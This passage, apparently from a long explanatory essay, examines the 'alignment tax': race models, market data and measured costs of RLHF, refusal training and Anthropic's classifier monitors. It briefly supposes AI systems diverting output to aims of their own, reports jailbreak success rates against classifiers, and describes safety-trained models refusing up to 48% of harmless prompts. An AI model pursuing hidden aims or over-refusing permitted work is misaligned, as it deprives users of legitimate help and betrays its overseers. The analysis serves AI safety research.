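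Customers may take longer to respond to price. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, whose developers control all access to them, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (word fragments) on average, compared with $0.23 for open models, which anyone can download and run. The open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23% of the traffic, although their total usage was still growing. The two percentages do not cover exactly the same models, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many customers eventually switched. However, the price difference was eightfold, so this is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a 10% difference.

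Most developers would probably lose business more slowly than OpenRouter's data suggest. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expected to switch more slowly. Demirer and colleagues found that in any month more than half of firms used only one model. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for techniques that weaken or delay a model, but much less so for techniques that only make it slightly more expensive to run.

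Skipping alignment can also drive customers away. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. But customers reward only the alignment they notice. An assistant that books whichever flight will earn it the best rating might please people for years. Customers also have little reason to pay to prevent harm that would fall mostly on others. Their preferences therefore support alignment that improves the product, which may not include protection against a rare catastrophe.

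### Why a careful developer might not follow

Even a selfish developer wants to control its own system, so it has a reason to keep giving up efficiency for alignment when rivals do not. Christiano's earlier post *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* gives a simple model of this choice. Each system has an efficiency, measured against the cheapest system that can do the same task, and a safety level, the expected fraction of its output that goes to its user instead of to other ends. The user's gain is the product of the two.

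Suppose an unaligned system is fully efficient but diverts 20% of its output to aims of its own. Its user gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. An aligned system that is only 90% as efficient but diverts nothing yields 0.9, so the user does better with the aligned system. In general, the aligned system is the better choice in this model whenever the unaligned one would divert a larger fraction of its output than alignment loses in efficiency. If the aligned system were only a tenth as efficient, a selfish user would choose the unaligned one unless it seemed likely to divert more than 90%.

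This reason to pay for alignment is weaker than it looks, partly because nobody knows the diverted fraction in advance. If ten companies' estimates range from 2% to 40%, the most optimistic will skip alignment that costs 10%, and they may be wrong. The most efficient systems could therefore come from whichever company accepts the most risk, even if every company wants to stay in control. The model also includes only the user's own losses, but a company that skips alignment keeps all the savings and bears only a small part of the harm from a worldwide disaster. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, argued that safety in the sense of preventing human extinction is a common good, so developers have too little incentive to invest in it.

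A company that delegates work to AI may find it hard to stop if it later changes its mind. Christiano told the podcast AXRP that if delegation is much more efficient than any alternative, people worried about its effects may have no good way to opt out. They would have to accept a large loss individually or persuade many others to stop with them.

A developer with a lead can accept some delay and still finish first. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano considered a single safety-conscious project so far ahead that it could use safe but inefficient AI until it found a version that was both safe and efficient. If AI progressed from unimpressive to superhuman within weeks, even a tenfold loss of efficiency might be tolerable. The project would need ten weeks instead of one to gain control of events, which would matter only if a rival were close behind. Christiano did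 not think such a situation was likely.

Leads among products on sale appear to be short. Zhang and colleagues followed four developers' flagship models and found that each model faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of comparable or greater capability over its life, more than one every two weeks. A developer may have a longer lead in unreleased models, but alignment delays add up. If it starts six months ahead and alignment adds two months to each generation of models, its lead will be gone after three generations unless it gains time elsewhere.

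### Whether a common rule could stop the process

Christiano's doubts about regulation in 2017 were strongest for large gaps in efficiency between safe and unsafe projects. In the earlier post, he thought that informal cooperation might make up for a small gap. He expected that researchers would generally be happier working for projects they saw as good for people, so safe projects would attract somewhat better work and unsafe ones would be at a slight disadvantage. He did not think a modest gap would necessarily require an international agreement. The places where AI development is most efficient could act on their own, and their rules would need to hinder unsafe projects only a little.

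He would have been surprised, however, if international politics could block unsafe systems many times more efficient than safe ones, and he pointed to the difficulty of nuclear disarmament. He thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap but was unlikely to handle a tenfold one.

Premise 5 is therefore easiest to doubt when alignment costs little. A modest penalty may deter a company from breaking a rule that costs it 10%, but if breaking the rule would make its systems ten times as productive, the company may risk a severe penalty or move abroad.

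### From losing ground to losing influence

If careful developers keep using alignment methods that put them at a disadvantage and gradually fall behind competitors, how much influence they lose depends on whether those methods set them back once or slow their growth.

If two groups of developers have equal budgets, but only the careful group pays 10% more for aligned systems, that group gets 1/1.1, or 91%, as much AI for its money. It then has about 48% of the total instead of 50%, a loss roughly proportional to the extra cost. If both groups grow at the same rate afterwards, the careful group keeps that 48% indefinitely.

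The result is different if both groups reinvest what their systems earn and alignment takes a tenth of the return every year. If the careless group grows by 30% a year, the careful one grows by 27%. The time it takes for the careless group to double in size relative to the careful one is

ln 2 / ln(1.30/1.27) ≈ 30 years.

With a tenfold gap in returns, the careful group would grow by only 3% a year, and the doubling would take about three years. The table gives the careful group's share of the total in each case.

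| Effect of alignment | Start | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% extra cost, same growth | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Growth of 27% against 30% | 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |
| Growth of 3% against 30% | 50% | 9% | 0.1% | Almost nothing |

*Technical and social approaches to AI safety* contains a similar calculation. Christiano estimated that a tenfold boost in productivity would multiply a group's relative influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average economic growth or with returns on other investments. His figures fit resources that grow ten times as fast as a usual rate of about 3.5% or 7% a year. He therefore assumed that higher productivity raises the growth rate itself, as it would if the owners reinvested the proceeds.

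A small alignment cost becomes decisive by this route only if it keeps slowing the careful developers' growth for decades, and it might not. A company's growth also depends on how many chips it can buy and how much investors will lend, and an alignment technique may become cheaper over time. If the careless group started out growing 30% a year and the careful group 27%, but the gap halved every three years, the careless group would never get much more than 10% ahead. This is one reason to care about Christiano's sublinear criterion. Thirty years would also give governments time to notice the trend and respond, whereas three years might not.

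A small cost could be decisive much sooner in Kokotajlo's sudden takeoff, where a short delay is enough to lose. It could also matter if a single unaligned system could cause a catastrophe, as in the example of the twentieth developer, because the cost would give the last few developers a reason to skip alignment. Their growth relative to everyone else would hardly matter. Removing the cost would remove their reason to skip alignment, but it would not stop someone who wanted an unaligned system for its own sake.

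### The argument from honest assessment

Christiano also argued for a strict standard on the grounds that researchers can easily tell when a technique is plausibly competitive but find it very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. If a technique forbids developers to use some method, anyone can see that this may put them at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how useful the method turns out to be.

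Suppose a researcher in 2017 had proposed an alignment technique that ruled out large, opaque neural networks. A supporter could have guessed that developers would find other methods nearly as good, and nobody could have disproved this. The leading AI systems are now large neural networks, so developers who adopted the technique would have given up almost all of the capabilities these systems have.

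Christiano worried that, when the future is uncertain, people can very easily be too optimistic about whether a loss of competitiveness will be acceptable. Requiring a technique to be fully competitive leaves less room for such optimism. He also wanted techniques that work with many different ways of building AI, because he thought success in every situation researchers can foresee is a good sign that a technique will work in those they can't.

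This argument works with much weaker versions of the five premises. It holds even if companies would tolerate a 10% or 20% cost, as long as a very large one would matter and researchers tend to underestimate costs. But it can also be hard to judge whether a technique is fully competitive, as Christiano's uncertainty about the overhead of amplification shows. A strict standard also doesn't prevent the opposite mistake of rejecting a technique that companies would have tolerated, so how far the standard should guide the choice of research is a separate question.

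## Models and experiments on races between developers

Whether a company would tolerate a 10% or 20% alignment cost depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists and AI researchers study such choices with game theory, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

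Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the range of capabilities, µ, is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both have chosen the safety level *s*, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

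*s* = µ/(2*e*).

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The calculation changes if everyone knows all the capabilities. If the leader has safety level *s* and is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety to *s* − Δ or lower. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if *s* is Δ/*e* or less, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or chooses complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

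The model's formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams, enmity and range | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

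Less enmity and a wider range of capabilities reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities, µ, is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity, *e*, is 0.5 and µ is 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on the enmity between teams, as the second and third rows of the table show.

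Sharing the prize works like a reduction in enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes, provided every competitor has signed. If the pledge covers half the profits, and companies value donated money at 80% of money kept, an enmity of 1 acts like an enmity of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. In the two-team race with µ = 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 45%, and each company's expected payoff, before it learns who is ahead, rises from 0.17 to 0.36. The companies therefore have a selfish reason to sign, although a winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

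### Cheaper computation and subsidies

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computation and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. In the basic version, a disaster caused by any developer harms all of them.

Performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β and safety is *s* = *AX*ₛ^α *p*^(−θ), where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computation used for each. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 4 is an 80% chance. The exponents α and β describe how quickly extra computation improves safety and performance, and θ describes how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Jensen and colleagues treated a high θ as a large safety tax.

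If computation becomes cheaper and a developer buys *k* times as much for both purposes, its safety is multiplied by *k*^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, four times the computation raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 40% if θ is 0.5, and halves them if θ is 2. Developers would also adjust how they divide their spending. Jensen and colleagues solved for the equilibrium numerically and found the same threshold for identical developers: more expensive computation makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Cheap computation is therefore dangerous when alignment fails to keep up with capability, a situation Christiano's sublinear criterion is meant to rule out.

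Unless θ is low, subsidising one developer with a small discount on its computation makes a disaster more likely. A discount so large that its rivals can't compete pushes the risk towards zero, because the subsidised developer no longer needs to spend as much on performance. When θ is high, helping the more productive developer is usually safer than helping a weaker one, because two closely matched developers both spend too little on safety.

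Subsidizing computation for the more cautious developer increases safety if that developer is much more cautious than its rivals, but often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more cautious. The subsidy applies to computation in general, so the recipient can spend it on performance.

### The incentive to race, in numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going through a "takeoff period". The period begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computation for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

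The danger of a catastrophe rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them.

Gan divided the incentive to race into three parts. *Discounting* means owners prefer to be paid sooner, at an assumed rate of 0.25% a month. The *contest* is over a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. The *shared hazard* is the danger that one lab's speed creates for everyone. That lab counts only its own share of the loss, which is a third.

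For a lab level with its rivals, finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25% from discounting and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Because the lab ignores two thirds of the damage, it accepts another month of delay only if the same delay at every lab would cut cumulative hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard and e is the base of natural logarithms.) Gan's general formula for this hurdle is

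*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

with *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a sensitivity κ of the odds to arrival dates, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value. Discounting supplies 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%, the shared hazard 0.5 and the contest 7.5. A common rule that sets one research share for every lab has a hurdle of only 0.25%, because it counts the whole loss and cannot change the labs' relative odds.

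| Arrangement | Computation for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

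The common rule almost stops capability research, but the takeoff still ends within six years because the labs' total computation doubles every six months whatever they decide.

Requiring more safety work reduces risk much less if speed is not limited. If every lab must use 25% of its computation for safety, racing labs put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on research lowers the risk to about 4%.

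Better safety research also leads competing labs to speed up, which offsets part of its benefit. If each month of research produced a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% after the labs speed up. For the same reason, Gan expected the race not to slow under the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but sets no speed limit.

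Restraint by one lab also achieves little. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule would, because no lab could get ahead. But Gan noted that real releases come late, leave some research out and reach foreign rivals.

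These figures all describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The strength of safety research comes from the same example, in which the risk is 40% if the government caps it. Gan assumed the research and safety shares, the discount rate and the size of the prize, then set the sensitivity of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research. The model is therefore not evidence that labs race at that speed. Its more informative result is that discounting and shared hazard alone would not make them race that fast.

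The contest's share of the danger depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%.

If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. If it is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits the assumed 50% share, because labs would spend more than 50% on research even without a prize. Gan cited surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5% to 10%. Those estimates should be lower than the model's figure because they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Still, the contest's large role depends on a high risk at full speed.

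### Whether rivals slow down too

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm exceeds the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits; otherwise there is no danger. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

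The outcome depends on the rate of disaster the firms would face if they raced ahead from the threshold. If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they cannot sustain restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these two values, either can persist.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a threshold that rises at half the firms' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If the threshold rises at nine tenths of top speed, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm gains less by running ahead.

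In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never slows down ends up with 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, and that small loss is enough to make it race. If the rival would join it in slowing down, the leader does better by slowing down.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. Unless the danger is high, the firms can sustain restraint only if each learns of the other's progress soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they use information mainly to decide how far to cut safety. Firms that can respond later can also use information to enforce restraint.

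Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts them towards speed and increases the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that they do so because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win.

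Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree with Gan that more competitors mean more risk, but they disagree about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. According to UChicago News, rivals should respond to a credible commitment to go slower by slowing down too. In Gan's model, the response to a slight slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's other stake in the industry, and speed up if it is worth less.

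Fudenberg and Koh also reached a more hopeful conclusion than Gan about severe danger, finding that it rules out constant racing in their model. Gan's labs keep racing up to a 75% risk, partly because they cannot respond to each other's pace and partly because Gan set the strength of the contest so that they would race.

Extra resources have no consistent effect on safety either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. This reduces the risk in markets below the critical size but increases it in larger ones. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the effect of cheap computation depends on how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve. Restricting computation could therefore make AI safer or less safe, and neither group measured which case applies to the AI industry.

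### When customers pay for safety

Most of these models leave out the possibility that safety helps a developer sell its product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examined a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If the model gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the loss. Agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, and the provider can profit from safety even if nobody holds it responsible for accidents. The provider's return on safety training grows with the number of agencies, since the same training helps all of them.

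The provider may still spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose the agencies pay flat subscriptions, the provider gets half of the gains in bargaining, and its *n* training examples are worth √*n* of an agency's own. As long as the agencies also do some safety training, the provider will collect only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies then add their own training until they reach the level of safety they want. Competition between them generally pushes that level above the one that maximises their joint profits.

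Competition can increase spending on safety when the buyer bears the harm. But Tsoy excluded catastrophic risk and assumed that extra safety training does not make the model less useful, so this result applies to data and training that prevent ordinary accidents, not to techniques that weaken the model.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online in pairs. In each round, the players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

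From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

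The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race if both players make the same choice throughout.

| Maximum setback risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher risk levels, always choosing Unsafe does worse than always choosing Safe against a Safe opponent, but better against an Unsafe one. A player who wants to be careful therefore has reason to watch what the opponent does.

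The experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The other findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents' choices. If a player had just chosen Safe in a level race and the opponent had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high as if the opponent had also chosen Safe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

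The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was that being behind lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

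Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared hazard in Gan's model.

The round payoffs fit a formula in *To regulate or not* (2019), which adds a chance that outsiders discover a team's unsafe work and refuse to use its product. In a single round, Safe earns more points than Unsafe against an Unsafe opponent once the chance of discovery exceeds 32%, and against a Safe opponent once it exceeds 58%. Inspections would therefore have to be more reliable to keep a team from cheating first than to keep others from copying it.

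Computer simulations cannot easily replace human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. The models differed widely in how they responded to opponents and to their position in the race, and presenting the same rules differently could change their choices. Models that recalled the rules well could still track the state of the game poorly.

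### How large a tax the models allow

Race models can show what makes developers more willing to bear an alignment tax, but they don't supply a percentage. The model by Armstrong and colleagues comes close if one lets full safety cost *t* units of score instead of one. The score becomes *c* − *ts*, and dividing by *t* gives the original model with a capability range of µ/*t*. When nobody knows any capability, *n* teams choose full safety as long as

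*t* ≤ µ/(*en*).

With enmity at 1, two developers will accept a tax of up to half the range of capabilities, and five developers up to a fifth. If capabilities are public, the leader accepts the full tax when it is no more than the leader's lead divided by enmity. A developer that is six months ahead would accept a delay of up to six months at an enmity of 1 and up to twelve months at 0.5. It can accept a delay longer than its lead because the second developer would rather lose to a safe system than win with a dangerous one.

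These limits are all above zero, so competition alone does not rule out alignment methods that put a developer at a disadvantage. But the limits depend on enmity, which is hard to measure because it compares a company's dislike of losing with its fear of a catastrophe. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, so it does not apply to executives who think a catastrophe is unlikely whatever they do.

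Gan's hurdle is a limit on delay. If a technique set every lab back by a month and reduced cumulative hazard by 3%, labs under a common rule would adopt it, but competing labs would not. The contest between labs accounts for most of the hurdle's height, and the market data in the previous section suggest that this contest could be stronger than Gan assumed. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a year's progress multiplies a model's share of usage on OpenRouter by about 15, compared with 2.5 in Gan's model. That would make the contest about three times as sensitive to arrival dates, and in that model doubling the sensitivity is enough to make labs put 95% of their computation into research.

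However, the data measure current usage, while the prize in the model is a lasting commercial one. Customers who switch quickly to a better system can leave it as easily, so the same data may mean that arriving first is worth less in the long run.

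## What alignment costs in performance and computation today

Whether a developer can bear the alignment tax depends on how large the tax is. Researchers have been measuring it on language models since 2021, and their results range from a loss of two thirds of a model's reasoning accuracy to a clear improvement in the product. The studies used different models and counted different things as alignment.

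### InstructGPT and the effect of model size

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to each prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

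The new model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing RLHF with more of GPT-3's original text-prediction training. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. The original training text could also bring back some of the behaviour that RLHF was meant to remove. The losses may have mattered little to customers, since only about 18% of their use was classification or question answering, and 57% was open-ended writing or brainstorming.

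Computation was a small part of the cost. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (days of work at a quadrillion operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike also counted staff, contractors and software, and guessed that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. He thought most of this cost did not depend on the size of the model, so the same work would cost only 0.5–2% as much as a model ten times as expensive. Christiano's sublinear criterion requires this kind of decline. But Leike expected developers to put more effort into aligning larger models, so the share might not fall that fast.

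Larger models also seem to lose less performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The alignment technique was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing code, presumably by confusing them, but had little effect on models with 13 billion parameters or more. It filled over half of the text a model could take in at once, so the researchers also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. This required extra training once, but the models no longer had to process the prompt at every use.

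In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with RLHF. Small models got worse on many kinds of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and performed about the same when it included some. The researchers warned that studying alignment only in small models could mislead people about large ones.

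*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares models of different sizes within the OLMo and Gemma open model families. Before instruction training, the gap in uncertainty between models and professional writers was about the same at every size. Instruction training widened the gap, but by less in larger models.

The tax also depends on how far developers push the training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that a model's benchmark performance fell further as it earned more reward. Of the remedies the paper compares, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off. Developers who use this method can choose how much alignment to give up for performance, so any single figure for the tax of RLHF applies to only one balance between the two.

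### Refusals and reasoning

Losses were larger for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The refusals in one set were short and all used the same brief reasoning, while those in the other set, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about each question. The table gives average accuracy on three math and science tests and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

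| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals erased everything the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain preserved most of the gain, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Both took only 10 to 15 minutes of training on eight chips, so a technique can require very little computation and still make the product much worse.

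These losses varied between models. On graduate-level science questions, a DeepSeek model lost only one point of accuracy with SafeChain, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

The DeepSeek result suggested that performance drops most when models learn from reasoning unlike their own. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. They asked the model to put the reasoning and refusals in its own words, discarded rambling attempts, and trained it on the result. Training on three sets of refusals in their original wording had cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, 21.1% and 40.7%. With the model's own wording, accuracy was 48.7%, 42.3% and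 44.1%. Its average safety score stayed above 96% with each set.

Much of the original loss therefore came from crude training, though a loss of 9 to 16 points remained. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. They took this as a sign that the model could already recognise such requests and that training mainly activates this knowledge.

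Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the remaining conflict mathematically. Each training step has a direction *s* in which to change the model's weights for safety and a direction *r* for reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that *s*·*r* is negative, their method replaces *s* with

*s′* = *s* − (*s*·*r* / ‖*r*‖²) *r*.

For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 2), then *s′* is (0, 2). This removes the part of the safety step that moved the weights against reasoning and keeps the rest. The protection is exact only for very small steps and covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

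The training made both models much safer and barely changed their average scores across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the 14-billion-parameter model from 73.4% to 73.8%. But the smaller model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It also refused 48% of harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones, up from 5% before the training. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training data, the refusal rate fell to 22%, but safety scores dropped by about three points.

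They described the safety tax as effectively eliminated, but their formal definition counts only lost reasoning ability. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a broader definition, which counts any loss of usefulness on harmless queries compared with the same model before safety training. By that definition, much of the tax had shifted from lost reasoning ability to refusals of harmless questions the model could have answered.

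### Classifiers that screen conversations

A developer can use a second model to monitor the main one instead of retraining it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers and block harmful material, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trained these classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to bypass it, but it refused too many requests and needed a lot of computation.

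An improved version reduced the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it required 23.7% more computation and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, reports that these drawbacks made the system less practical to deploy. This is some of the most direct evidence that measured losses in performance and efficiency can hold back a safety technique, even at a company with a strong public commitment to safety.

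Anthropic kept the technique and reduced its overhead. Judging each prompt together with its answer cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%. To reduce that increase, Anthropic divided the work into two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which takes little computation because it applies a simple formula to numbers that Claude's network already computes. It screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The final system adds about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness.

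Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. At that level of spending, an overhead of 23.7% would cost about $640 million a year, and an overhead of 1% about $27 million. The probe also partly solves the problem of checkers having to grow with the models they check. It does one multiplication for each number it reads, while a layer of the network does thousands, so its share of the computation should fall as networks get wider. The second-stage classifier may still have to grow, but it reads only a small part of the traffic.

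### Filtered data and weaker substitutes

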